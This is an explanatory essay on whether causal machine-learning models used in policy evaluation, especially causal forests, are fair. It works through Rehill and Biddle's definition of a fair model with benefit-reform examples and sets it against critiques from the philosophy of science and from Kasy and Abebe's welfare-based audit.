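# Fairness of causal models that inform policy: giving decision-makers what they need to judge just outcomes

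## What a causal model tells a policymaker

In policy evaluation, a causal model is a statistical model that estimates how much a policy changes an outcome, such as earnings or school attendance, compared with what would have happened without it. Evaluators have traditionally reported this effect as a single number for everyone in a programme. Over the past decade or so, statisticians and economists have adapted machine learning to the task, and the newer methods also estimate how the effect varies between different kinds of people. IZA World of Labor's *Machine learning for causal inference in economics*, an overview for policy readers, recommends using these estimates to redesign programmes and direct limited money to the groups most likely to benefit.

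Both uses raise questions of fairness, because someone has to decide whose gains count and how much. Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods*, call a causal model fair when it gives a decision-maker the information needed to judge accurately whether a policy's outcomes are just. The content and trustworthiness of that information depend on how the estimates are produced.

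### Potential outcomes

Consider a person who may or may not attend a job-training course. Write Y(1) for the earnings this person would have next year after attending, and Y(0) for the earnings the same person would have next year after staying away. These are the person's two potential outcomes, and the treatment effect is the gap between them:

τ = Y(1) − Y(0)

The effect of a training course on earnings is earnings with the course minus earnings without it. The term "treatment" is borrowed from medicine and covers any policy under study. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative, so "the effect of training" has no definite meaning until someone states whether the alternative is no help or the job centre's ordinary service.

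Nobody can observe both outcomes. The person either attends or stays away, so only one of the two earnings figures ever exists. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The school can record the child's test score in June, but not the score the same child would have got from the standard programme. Trying one option and then the other works for a light switch, because we can plausibly assume that the room has not changed in the meantime. That assumption fails for a jobseeker, who two years later is older and has a different work history.

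Evaluators get round the problem by replacing the one person with many:

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

E stands for the average over everyone in the study. The right-hand side is useful because its two terms can be estimated from different people. If a lottery decides who attends the course, the mean earnings of those who attend estimate E[Y(1)] and the mean earnings of the rest estimate E[Y(0)]. The difference between the two means estimates the average effect, but each person's own effect remains unknown.

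### Average, group and individual effects

Suppose a benefit reform reaches 1,000 people, 800 from a country's ethnic majority and 200 from a minority, with the effects on yearly income below. (A real evaluator would have to estimate every dollar figure.)

| Who | People | Effect per person, per year | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority members | 800 | $1,000 (group effect) | $800,000 |
| Minority members | 200 | $0 (group effect) | $0 |
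| Everyone | 1,000 | $800 (average effect) | $800,000 |

The average effect is $800, but no one in the table gains $800. A minister who sees only the bottom row would reasonably think the reform helps people in general. The group effects, which are the average effects within each named group, show that it does nothing for a fifth of the people in the table. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) gives a harsher example, a drug that cures 70% of patients and makes the other 30% much worse. The drug's average effect is positive, but it is still unclear whether a regulator should approve it.

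Machine-learning methods go below the level of named groups. Their target is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

or, in words, the average treatment effect among people whose recorded characteristics X take the particular values x. Statisticians call it the conditional average treatment effect. A model's estimate of it for the characteristics of one person is that person's estimated individual effect. If x stands for "woman, 34, two children, three years out of work", the number looks personal, but it is still an average over people who share those entries in the database.

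That average can differ greatly from a person's own effect. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, described a population in which each person's effect is 1 + X + Z, where the data include X but not Z. For one correlation between X and Z, the average effect is 1 at every value of X, so a perfect model would return 1 for everybody. But the true effects follow a bell curve around 1 with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the treatment harms roughly 36% of these people.

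The estimated effects also depend on which characteristics the analyst uses. If the records behind the benefit table omit ethnicity and contain nothing that correlates with it, the estimated individual effect is $800 for all 1,000 people, even with no statistical error in the model. Vegetabile also gives a randomised experiment in which the average effect is x² + 1 when the analyst sorts people by one characteristic and 3 − x² when the analyst sorts them by another. Both curves are correct, although the first rises away from the middle of the scale and the second falls.

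Even the effect of a treatment on a single person may not be fixed. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* that it can change with the moment of treatment, from one run of a study to the next, by chance, and with errors in measuring the outcome. They found that one reasonable definition of the effect can give a positive value and another a negative value for the same person in the same sample, even in a randomised trial where all the usual assumptions hold.

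### Predicting an outcome and estimating an effect

Much of the machine learning in government predicts outcomes, such as who will still be out of work in a year. Such a model estimates E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among people with characteristics x, and its owners can later check the predictions against what happened. A causal model estimates the difference between two possible outcomes, only one of which is ever observed. Wager and Athey (2015) explain in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* that researchers therefore cannot train a model on true effects and generally cannot test it against them in new data.

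Confusing the two tasks can send help to the wrong people. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) studies an experiment in which the City University of New York and the behavioural-design organisation ideas42 texted and emailed randomly chosen students reminders to renew their federal financial aid applications. More than 53,000 community-college students took part in 2017 and 2018. The reminders raised the share who filed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in the first year (6.4 percentage points before rounding) and from 38% to 50% in the second.

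Athey and colleagues then compared rules for choosing whom to remind when a college can't remind everyone. One common rule, starting with the students predicted to be least likely to file, did very poorly because reminders helped those students least. Reminders most helped students with a middling predicted chance of filing, who needed only some prompting. The researchers estimated that in one year, reminding the best-chosen half of the students would have achieved around 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone. A rule based on a causal forest (described below) beat random choice, but its estimates were noisy, and a simpler statistical model built on the predicted filing rates did considerably better.

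### Assumptions behind a causal reading

Since a person's missing outcome has to come from other people, a causal estimate rests on assumptions about who can stand in for whom.

The most demanding assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding. Confounding is distortion that arises when treated and untreated people differ in ways that affect the outcome: those who sign up for training may be more driven, and would have earned more anyway. Let W be 1 for a treated person and 0 for an untreated one. The assumption is then

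{Y(0), Y(1)} ⟂ W | X

which reads: among people with the same recorded characteristics, treatment has nothing to do with the potential outcomes, as if a lottery had assigned it. A real lottery guarantees this. Without one, the analyst is betting that the records hold everything that matters. Vegetabile simulated a lost bet by letting an unrecorded trait influence who got treated. The mean squared error of the estimated effects rose from 0.02 or less to 5.7, although he had given the model the correct mathematical form. Assumptions of this kind are, as Holland says, usually untestable.

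The data must also contain overlap between treated and untreated people:

0 < P(W = 1 | X = x) < 1

Every kind of person must have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated (the formal theory also requires both chances to stay above a fixed minimum). If every recent immigrant in a region receives the training, there are no untreated recent immigrants to compare them with, and any estimate of its effect on them is extrapolated from other people. Small groups are the most likely to lack a comparison group, and they are often the groups for whom fairness is a concern.

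Finally, there must be no spillovers, meaning that one person's treatment must not change another person's outcome. If trained jobseekers take vacancies that untrained ones would have filled, comparing the two groups overstates the gain from training because it includes the losses of the untrained. Statisticians usually pair this condition with a requirement that the treatment be the same for everyone who gets it. Vegetabile gives the example of 100-milligram aspirins, each equivalent to the next, but training courses are seldom that uniform.

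### How a causal forest works

An evaluator can estimate group effects by hand, by choosing groups in advance and comparing treated with untreated people in each. This works well when someone already knows which groups matter. If nobody does, and the evaluator tries one group after another, some large differences will turn up by chance. The causal forest automates the search and includes a guard against these chance findings. Wager and Athey introduced the method, and *Generalized Random Forests* (Athey, Tibshirani and Wager 2016) gave it its present general form. *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning* (Rehill and Biddle 2023) concentrates on the causal forest as the most widely used method in the field. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Athey and Wager 2019) sets out the steps below, here with training as the treatment and earnings as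 the outcome.

**Nuisance models.** The analyst first fits two supporting models. Statisticians call them nuisance models because nobody wants their output for its own sake.

m(x) = E[Y | X = x]

e(x) = P(W = 1 | X = x)

The first model predicts earnings from a person's recorded characteristics, ignoring whether the person trained. The second model predicts the chance that the person trained. In the standard software, both are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts people into small final groups, called leaves, by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 40 or have children. Each person's prediction comes only from trees built without that person's data.

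**Residuals.** The analyst then subtracts each prediction from what happened:

Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ) and Wᵢ − e(Xᵢ)

The small i marks one person. If the models predict earnings of $30,000 and a 70% chance of training for a woman who trained and earned $32,000, her residuals are +$2,000 and +0.3. A woman with the same records who did not train has a treatment residual of −0.7. Subtracting the predictions removes the differences between trained and untrained people that the records can explain. In one set of simulations by Athey and colleagues, which had 800 people, confounding and varying effects, this cut the forest's error from 1.92 to 0.91. Where there was no confounding, it made almost no difference (0.85 without it, 0.87 with it). It cannot correct for a confounder missing from the records.

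**Splits.** Next the software grows a large number of trees, each on a random subsample of people. An ordinary decision tree divides people wherever that best improves the prediction of the outcome. A causal tree divides them where the treatment effect differs most, and ranks each possible division by a score:

Δ = (n₁ × n₂ / n²) × (τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)²

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people on the two sides, n is their sum, and τ̂₁ and τ̂₂ are the estimated effects on each side (the hat marks an estimate). The score is the squared difference in effects, weighted more heavily the closer the two sides are in size. For the 1,000 people in the benefit table, dividing by ethnic group scores 0.16 × 1,000² = 160,000, while dividing by odd and even birthdays scores about zero. A tree with access to ethnicity would therefore divide on it first. In practice the software uses a faster approximation to this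 score, and repeats the division inside each new group until the leaves are small.

A search for the biggest differences in effects will also pick up chance differences, and estimating the effects from the same people would report those as findings. Wager and Athey's remedy, called "honesty", is to use half of each subsample to decide where the tree splits and the other half to estimate the effects inside the leaves. Because the halves change from tree to tree, everyone's data serve both purposes somewhere in the forest. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) says honesty is usually used to reduce overfitting (taking noise for a pattern) and to make valid statistical inference easier. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) concludes that whether honesty improves accuracy depends on the context, and recommends checking this in each application.

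**Weights.** To estimate the effect for characteristics x, the software counts how often each person in the data lands in the same leaf as someone with those characteristics:

αᵢ(x) = (1/B) × Σₜ 1{i is in Lₜ(x)} / |Lₜ(x)|

B is the number of trees, Lₜ(x) is the leaf of tree t that x falls into, and |Lₜ(x)| is the number of people in that leaf. 1{…} equals one if person i is in that leaf and zero otherwise. With three trees, a person who shares a leaf of ten people with x in the first, a leaf of five in the second and no leaf in the third has a weight of (0.1 + 0.2 + 0) / 3 = 0.1. The weights add up to one. *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) describes the result as a learned neighbourhood, in which the data, not the analyst, determine which people count as close to x.

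**The weighted estimate.** The last formula brings the pieces together:

τ̂(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) × (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) × (Wᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) / Σᵢ αᵢ(x) × (Wᵢ − e(Xᵢ))²

The estimate is how much unexplained earnings goes with each unit of unexplained training among people similar to x. When a fifty-fifty lottery assigned the training, the estimate is close to the trained neighbours' mean earnings minus the untrained neighbours' mean earnings.

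The evaluator gets an estimated effect for every person in the data, each with a margin of error. Wager and Athey proved that, under the assumptions above and some technical conditions, the estimates from their original forest approach the true τ(x) as the data grow. This guarantee is for large samples, and it applies to the average effect for people with characteristics x, not to any one person's own effect.

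In samples of ordinary size, the estimates will differ from person to person even if the true effects do not. Athey and Wager fitted a causal forest to data for 10,391 pupils in 76 American high schools, simulated from a real trial of a short exercise meant to persuade pupils that intelligence can grow. The average effect on achievement was large and positive. The individual estimates varied visibly, but neither of two tests found statistically significant variation in the true effects. An official who saw only a chart of the estimates could easily have concluded that the exercise helped some pupils more than others. The official could not have checked this by inspecting the model, because an average over thousands of trees has no general explanation that a person can follow.

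### Sensitive attributes and formal fairness criteria

Some characteristics in X are sensitive attributes, such as sex, ethnicity, disability or migration status, on which unequal treatment is morally or legally suspect. Deleting them from the data does not remove their influence, because other characteristics act as proxies for them. Rehill and Biddle give the American example of a model that does not use race but penalises people for living in a majority-black zip code. Computer scientists have responded with formal fairness criteria, which are mathematical rules that a model's outputs or decisions must satisfy across sensitive groups. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) reviews many of these criteria, including some that can be satisfied together only in special cases.

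One of the oldest requires equal rates of favourable decisions, and its usual name is demographic parity. Let Ŷ = 1 stand for a favourable decision and A for the sensitive attribute:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′)

Parity requires that the same share of each group get the favourable decision, so a music school (Tang and colleagues' running example) that admits 30% of its male applicants must admit 30% of its female applicants. The main drawback is that the rule forbids even a perfect predictor when the groups differ in the outcome for reasons nobody objects to. It can also conflict with allocating places by how much people would benefit. If the reform in the table had room for only 500 people, parity would assign 400 places to the majority and 100 to the minority, and those 100 places would raise nobody's income.

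Counterfactual fairness, which Tang and colleagues credit to Kusner and co-authors, applies to the individual. A decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | A = a, X = x)

The arrow means "with the attribute set to". If girls in a town have had fewer violin lessons than boys, then asking how the school would have treated a female applicant had she been male means supposing she had the extra lessons too, as well as changing her gender in the database. The calculation therefore needs a full causal account of how the attribute shapes everything else in the record, which Tang and colleagues call a rather strong assumption. Holland would have objected to setting the attribute at all, because in his framework a cause must be something each person could have been exposed to or not, and he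 denied that a student's race or gender qualifies.

Both criteria apply to Ŷ, a decision. Computer scientists built them for models that make decisions, or whose output settles the matter in practice. Rehill and Biddle observe that causal models mostly inform an official, who then decides. The $0 in the benefit table is a finding about the reform, not a decision to refuse anyone anything. The official who reads it may drop the reform, redesign it, or keep it and spend money on the minority in some other way.

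## The definition proposed by Rehill and Biddle, and its critics

The argument for the definition starts from who makes the decision. A model has direct power when its output determines the decision, as when a score above a cut-off automatically triggers a fraud investigation. It has indirect power when it informs a person who then decides, which is how causal models are mostly used in policy. Rehill and Biddle attribute this to the steps between evaluation and decision. The Australian textbook account they rely on lists five: officials identify the issues, analyse the options, choose policy instruments, consult, and coordinate with the rest of government. A model with direct power skips or simplifies these steps. For example, a causal forest built for several treatments could choose a programme for each jobseeker from a list, but it could not propose a programme outside the list or take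 account of evidence other than the programmes' effects.

If an official always follows a causal model's estimates, the model has direct power in practice, whatever the official's formal role and even if nobody chose to give it that power. Rehill and Biddle treat this as a real risk because people tend to defer to technical systems more than the evidence warrants (automation bias). In 2023 they knew of no government that had let a causal model decide in this way.

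Rehill and Biddle take their next premise from a 2016 survey of the ethics of algorithms by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues, which separates epistemic from normative concerns. Epistemic concerns are about the evidence an algorithm produces, which may be inconclusive, impossible to follow or biased. Normative concerns are about the effects on people, such as unfair outcomes or a loss of privacy and autonomy. The survey also lists traceability, meaning whether anyone can work out who is responsible for a harm, but Rehill and Biddle leave it aside. A model with direct power over people raises both kinds of concern at once. When an official makes the decisions, the model's evidence affects people only through what the official does with it.

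Rehill and Biddle do not give a formula for a fair outcome, for two reasons. A refused loan is plainly bad for the applicant, but a low effect estimate is neither good nor bad for the person it describes until somebody acts on it. They also think that weighing competing interests is the main thing a human adds to the process. They therefore define the fair outcome as the one that best matches the decision-maker's own value judgement. A model is unfair, on their definition, when it obscures the facts so that the decision-maker cannot choose the policy that fits that judgement. This allows policies that deliberately favour a disadvantaged group, which a rule requiring equal rates of favourable decisions would forbid.

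### What equalised estimates would hide

An analyst therefore should not adjust effect estimates to make them equal across groups. For example, the benefit reform from the previous section is worth $1,000 a year to each of 800 majority members and nothing to 200 minority members. If the analyst requires the average estimate to be the same in both groups and keeps the total gain at $800,000, the estimates of $1,000 and $0 both become $800.

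Now suppose the minister has an alternative, a flat payment that would raise everyone's income by $700 at the same cost. The minister thinks a dollar matters more to minority members, who are poorer, and gives them a welfare weight of 2. (A welfare weight is how much a gain to one person counts relative to the same gain to another.)

| Estimates the minister sees | Weighted gain from the reform | Weighted gain from the payment | Minister's choice |
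|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 and $0 | 800 × $1,000 + 2 × 200 × $0 = $800,000 | 800 × $700 + 2 × 200 × $700 = $840,000 | Payment |
| $800 and $800 | 800 × $800 + 2 × 200 × $800 = $960,000 | $840,000 | Reform |

The adjustment meant to protect the minority leads a minister who favours the minority to pick the policy that gives it nothing. It also hides that the choice depends on values. On the true effects, the payment is better whenever the minority's weight exceeds about 1.7, and the reform is better below that. On the equalised estimates, the reform looks better at every positive weight, because it appears to give everyone $800, compared with $700 from the payment.

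Rehill and Biddle use the example of a linguistic minority that gains little from a programme, perhaps because nobody offers the service in its language. An official who sees the low estimate can have the service translated. If a computer sets eligibility from the estimates, however, it excludes the group because of that same low estimate. Rehill and Biddle accept that formal fairness criteria are useful in this case, and statisticians have developed methods for it. In *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning*, Kim and Zubizarreta (2023) estimate effects under fairness constraints and work out how much welfare the best available policy loses as a result. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) belongs to the same line of work. Neither paper conflicts with the definition, as long as nobody gives an official the constrained estimates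 as a description of what the policy does.

### Three routes to an unfair outcome

An official using a causal model can reach an unfair outcome because the modelling is poor, because the model steers the official's decision, or because the official knowingly makes an unfair decision.

Poor modelling means that the estimates are wrong. One error Rehill and Biddle discuss is adjusting for a variable that the treatment changed. If a training course worked by moving people into better occupations, adjusting for their occupation after the course removes part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure. Such a variable can improve the fit of the nuisance models while making the effect estimate worse, and it may be hard to spot in a large administrative dataset. Rehill and Biddle add that no study is sometimes better than a biased one, because an official without a study knows how little is known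 and may interview participants instead.

Steering can happen even when every estimate is correct. A causal forest produces a long list of differences between people, which may encourage officials to narrow eligibility for a programme they would otherwise have kept open to all. It may also lead them to treat the size of an effect as a measure of who deserves help. Rehill and Biddle cite a study of cash transfers to very poor people in Niger, where payments by mobile phone improved outcomes more than payments in physical cash. The study covered only areas with mobile coverage. In a wider programme, people in remote places with poor coverage would probably have gained less because of this further deprivation, and sending the money where the estimated effect was highest would have penalised them for it. The example is partly hypothetical, and Rehill and Biddle say there was no evidence either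 way on whether these methods push officials towards conditional programmes.

An official may have a good model, understand it, and still make an unjust decision. Rehill and Biddle exclude this case from their account of a model's fairness. They argue that statistical methods should not be used to second-guess the person with authority to make value judgements. An analyst who altered the estimates to prevent a bad decision would be taking over that authority without telling anyone. Calling the model unfair would also lead people to try to fix the model, when better data or a clearer chart would not change the decision.

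### What information a value judgement needs

If a fair model supplies the information that a value judgement requires, one has to know what information different value judgements require. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1986), in *Information and invariance in normative choice*, observed that any principle of choice uses some types of information and ignores others, and that one can assess a principle by what it "rules out". Majority voting, he notes in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice*, counts people's votes but takes no direct account of how rich or poor they are or how strongly they feel. His earlier lecture, *On Weights and Measures* (1977), applies this analysis to theories of justice, including utilitarianism, John Rawls's theory and historical entitlement theories such as Robert Nozick's.

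The benefit reform can be read in the same way. The value judgements below are simplified versions of those theories and of a concern with equality between groups.

| Value judgement | Information it needs | What effect estimates leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Raise total income | Average effect, number of people, cost | Cost |
| Help the poorest first | Who the poorest are, and the effect on them | Incomes without the reform |
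| Narrow the gap between groups | Both group effects and both groups' incomes | Incomes without the reform |
| Give people what they are owed | Past contributions, promises and wrongs | Nearly everything |

A minister concerned only with total income does not need the group effects, because the average of $800 ranks the reform above the $700 payment, as the true effects do. A minister who wants to narrow the gap between the groups also needs to know what each group earns now, even if the effects are estimated perfectly. If majority members earn $30,000 and minority members $20,000, the reform widens the gap from $10,000 to $11,000. If those incomes are reversed, the same effects narrow the gap to $9,000.

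So a model cannot be fair in the abstract. It can only be fair for a given value judgement, and the same output may serve one minister well and mislead the next. Rehill and Biddle do not offer a procedure for applying their definition, but it can be turned into four questions to put to any case:

1. Which value judgement is at stake?
2. What information does that judgement need?
3. What did the model supply?
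4. What could a user wrongly conclude?

Asking the questions in that order helps because someone who starts with the model's output will tend to consider only the value judgements that the output can inform, and effect estimates inform some much better than others. Published evaluations often don't state a value judgement, so the reader has to try several. The last question covers mistakes that a careful but busy official could make with correct numbers, such as treating the average effect among similar people as the effect on one particular person.

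The definition has attracted little discussion in print. Rehill's 2024 review, *How do applied researchers use the Causal Forest?*, cites the 2023 paper, but other researchers do not appear to have adopted the definition or published a critique of it. The most serious objections come from older and related debates.

### Whether evidence can be free of values

Under this definition, the model supplies the facts and the official makes the value judgments. Philosophers of science have argued for more than seventy years about whether anyone can divide the work this way. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has therefore judged that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive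 risk. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended it to much earlier choices in research, such as how to classify an ambiguous tissue sample in a toxicology study. In a later chapter, *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she describes how, after the experience of the 1930s and 1940s, philosophers tried to keep cultural values out of the justification of theories.

The problem arises in any evaluation with small groups. Suppose the estimated effect on minority members is $300 a year, with a margin of error from −$100 to $700. An analyst could write "no evidence that minority members benefit" or "minority members probably benefit". Both fit the data. The first could lead a minister to scrap a programme that helps, and the second could leave a failing one in place. An analyst who chooses between them is making a value judgement about which mistake is worse.

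Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Rudner had foreseen this answer and thought it only moved the problem, since a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that the hypothesis has that probability. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, arguing that they cannot avoid value judgements because of the form in which they must communicate their results and the difference between private and public decisions. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, answers that advisers can avoid them by stating uncertainties explicitly and wording findings carefully, and gives the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as an example. A reply,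 *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, maintains that the panel still has to translate its claims, so the original objection still applies.

Others defend value freedom as something to aim for. Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht (2023), in *Value-Free Ideal Is an Epistemic Ideal*, begin their case against Douglas by analysing what an ideal is. *Inductive risk*, an article on whether Douglas's argument succeeds, formulates the ideal as a duty to avoid significant value judgements "as much as possible" in genuinely scientific choices. That version is compatible with scientists making some value judgements.

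For Rehill and Biddle's purposes, it matters most whether the official can undo the analyst's choice. Betz's advice works well for the margin of error. Given "$300, and plausibly anything from −$100 to $700", a minister can apply a personal view of which mistake is worse. The advice helps much less with choices that the reported numbers don't reveal, such as measuring yearly income rather than hours of work or health, or comparing ethnic groups rather than regions. No statement of uncertainty about the $300 would reveal that measuring a different outcome might have led to a different conclusion. The objection therefore doesn't refute the definition, but it adds the condition that the analyst disclose such choices or, better, settle them with the official before fitting the model.

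### Accuracy and measurement

A statistician might object that the definition only demands accurate models and calls this fairness. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) support this view in *What Is Fairness?*, a paper on fairness in prediction. They argue that a model cannot be unfair in itself, because only actions towards people can be fair or unfair. In their account, fairness problems arise when a model's predictions are badly calibrated for individuals, so fairness requires good predictive performance and should not be traded against it.

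Accuracy is necessary, but overall accuracy, the usual measure, can rank models in the wrong order for a particular value judgement. Take two models of the benefit reform. The first estimates an effect of $800 for everybody. This is $200 too low for majority members and $800 too high for minority members, so its mean squared error is 0.8 × 200² + 0.2 × 800² = 160,000. The second misses everyone's effect by $450, up or down at random, so its mean squared error is 450² = 202,500. The first model is better by this measure. But averaging the second model's estimates within each group gives close to $1,000 for the majority and $0 for the minority, because the random errors largely cancel. A minister who cares about the minority would therefore learn from the less accurate model that the reform gives them almost nothing on average.

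Correct estimates can also mislead. Rehill and Biddle take an example from the economists Phillip Heiler and Michael Knaus, in which a vocational training programme appears to help men more than women. The men were more likely to train for trades and the women for lower-paid service jobs. The difference in outcomes is real, but an official would be wrong to conclude that women benefit less from training, because the two groups received different training.

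These examples show that the definition requires more than accuracy, but not that it is specific to machine learning. Rehill and Biddle acknowledge that one could count any poor causal estimate as a fairness problem. They reply that the label is useful for complex models because these are opaque, so their builders and users may not see what has gone wrong. That explains why such models need more checking, but an ordinary average, which is not opaque, can hide the minority's $0 as thoroughly as a causal forest can.

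The lack of a metric is a more practical difficulty. An auditor can compute whether a hiring system selects men and women at equal rates. It is much less clear how the auditor would compute whether a minister had the information needed for an accurate value judgement. In principle one could write

loss = V(best choice given the true effects) − V(choice made with the model)

where V is the value of a policy by the decision-maker's own standard. In the earlier example, the minister who saw equalised estimates chose a reform worth $800,000 in weighted dollars over a payment worth $840,000, a loss of $40,000. That calculation needs the true effects and an exact statement of the minister's values, and real cases rarely come with either.

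Part of the standard is measurable, though. Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, test whether a model's individual estimates add up to the right group effects. They start from the fact that a randomised experiment gives a group effect directly, with no model in between:

group bias = (mean estimated effect in the group) − (mean outcome of its treated members − mean outcome of its untreated members)

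If a forest's estimates for minority members average $300 and the experiment shows no difference between treated and untreated minority members, the estimated group bias is $300. Such bias can arise even in well-run experiments, because the software fits one model to everyone and tends to pull estimates towards each other. Persson and colleagues found that adding the group to the data, or collecting more data, does not necessarily remove the bias. Subtracting the whole estimated bias is risky, since in a small group much of it may be noise. They therefore subtract only part of it, and less where the estimate is noisier.

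An evaluator could run this test on any randomised policy trial that records the groups of interest. It would detect a model that hides the minority's $0, but not whether the minister understood the $0. Without randomisation, there is no trustworthy benchmark to compare the model against. Formal fairness criteria are precise and easier to compute, but many of them conflict, so a policymaker still has to make a value judgement earlier, when choosing which to adopt.

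### Whose judgement counts

Suppose the minister dislikes the minority and wants a reform that excludes it. The estimates of $1,000 and $0 are exactly the information the minister needs, so the model is fair under the definition. Many people would find that hard to accept.

Rehill and Biddle think some value judgements are worse than others, and claim only that a machine-learning method is the wrong place to correct a bad one. One argument for this is that accurate estimates also help the minister's opponents. If the $0 estimate is published, a court or an opposition party can use it against the reform, whereas equalised estimates would have given the minister an excuse. This argument seems right, but it depends on the estimates being published, which the definition does not require.

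It also leaves a problem with the word "fair". In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that the whole debate about making algorithms fair is misdirected, because an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people. He wants critics to examine the organisations and politics around a system. Rehill and Biddle agree with much of this, since they too judge fairness by the outcome of a decision and not by a model's numbers. Yet they still call the model fair or unfair, and calling it fair could be mistaken for endorsing the policy. "Adequate for the decision-maker's judgement" would be a less attractive label, but it would avoid that confusion.

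The people who live under the policy have a related complaint. The minister who cares only about total income needs to know only the average effect of $800, so a model that reports nothing else counts as fair. The 200 minority members have different values and would want to know that the effect on them is $0. The definition gives them no claim to that information, because they are not the ones deciding.

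One reply is that the public can influence decisions in other ways, since consultation is among the steps between an evaluation and a decision, and voters can remove a minister. But people can't object in a consultation to something that the evidence leaves out. Rehill and Biddle concede some of this. They write that deferring to decision-makers kept them from engaging with arguments that may be important, and they mention that officials could use a model's complexity to hide an unpopular decision or avoid responsibility for it. An official who does this may understand the model well even though the public does not.

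A better reply is to widen the definition. The argument from indirect power does not restrict the relevant judge to a minister. Legislators, courts and citizens also judge whether a policy is just, and the same evidence can inform or mislead them. Under the wider definition, a fair model would have to serve the value judgements that people affected by the policy could reasonably bring to it. This standard would be considerably harder to meet, because a benefit claimant may still be unable to understand a result that a ministry's statistician can explain to a minister in an hour.

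### Judging algorithms by their effect on inequality

The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe reject formal fairness criteria for different reasons and arrive at a different standard. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object that leading criteria accept whatever the decision-maker is trying to achieve. One popular criterion, predictive parity, requires the people selected from each group to have the same average merit:

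E[M | W = 1, A = a] = E[M | W = 1] for every group a

M is merit, meaning whatever the decision-maker wants from people, such as productivity. W = 1 means a person is selected, and A is the sensitive attribute. If an employer can predict productivity perfectly and hires every productive applicant to maximise profit, the hiring is fair by this rule, however much inequality it produces.

They illustrate the conflict with a subsidy for hiring from a disadvantaged group. Applicants fall into two equal groups, half of each group is productive, and members of the disadvantaged group start one point behind in living standards. Getting the job adds one point. With the subsidy, the employer hires everyone except the unproductive members of the advantaged group. Three quarters of the applicants end up with one point and a quarter with two. When the government abolishes the subsidy, the employer hires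 only productive people. A quarter of the applicants then have no points, half have one and a quarter have two. The variance of living standards rises from 3/16 to 1/2, but predictive parity, which the subsidised hiring violated, now holds.

Kasy and Abebe also examined data on COMPAS, a risk score for predicting whether American defendants will reoffend. They compared the actual scores with two imagined alternatives. In one, Black defendants' scores are a point lower and white defendants' scores are a point higher. In the other, the scores perfectly predict reoffending within two years. "High-scoring" below means scoring above 4.

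| Scores | High-scoring defendants who reoffended (Black / white) | Mean jail time in days (Black / white) | Spread of the middle half of jail times, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 23.8 |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 25.0 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 59.9 |

Predictive parity improves down the table until it holds exactly. The racial gap in jail time nearly doubles between the first row and the second, from about 12 days to about 23, and stays roughly the same under perfect prediction. Perfect prediction also more than doubles the spread of jail times across all defendants. The jail times are estimates from a causal forest, which assumes that defendants with the same recorded characteristics received higher or lower scores as if at random. Kasy and Abebe call this assumption strong.

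In place of fairness criteria they propose an audit of what an algorithm does to the distribution of welfare. The auditor first chooses an outcome, a population and a measure ν of welfare or inequality, and then estimates

Δν ≈ α × average of [Δw(xᵢ) × g(xᵢ)]

Δw(x) is the change in the probability that people with characteristics x receive the treatment when the new algorithm replaces the old one. g(x) is how much treating these people changes the chosen measure, and α is the share of the population that the algorithm covers. The formula is exact for simple averages and otherwise an approximation for small changes. If the benefit reform goes from covering nobody to covering everybody, average income rises by $800. If the auditor instead measures the majority's average income minus the minority's, that difference rises by $1,000. The auditor must therefore make normative choices before the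 audit begins, which Kasy and Abebe list as "Step 0".

They add a perspective based on power, asking who gets to choose an algorithm's objective. One can work backwards from who receives a treatment to the welfare weights that would justify the allocation. If treating a person costs c and yields an average effect τ(x), treating them makes sense only when their weight exceeds c/τ(x). For a treatment that costs $500 and raises income by $1,000, the weight must exceed 0.5. This gives the public a way, missing from Rehill and Biddle's definition, to examine the values of an official who has never stated them.

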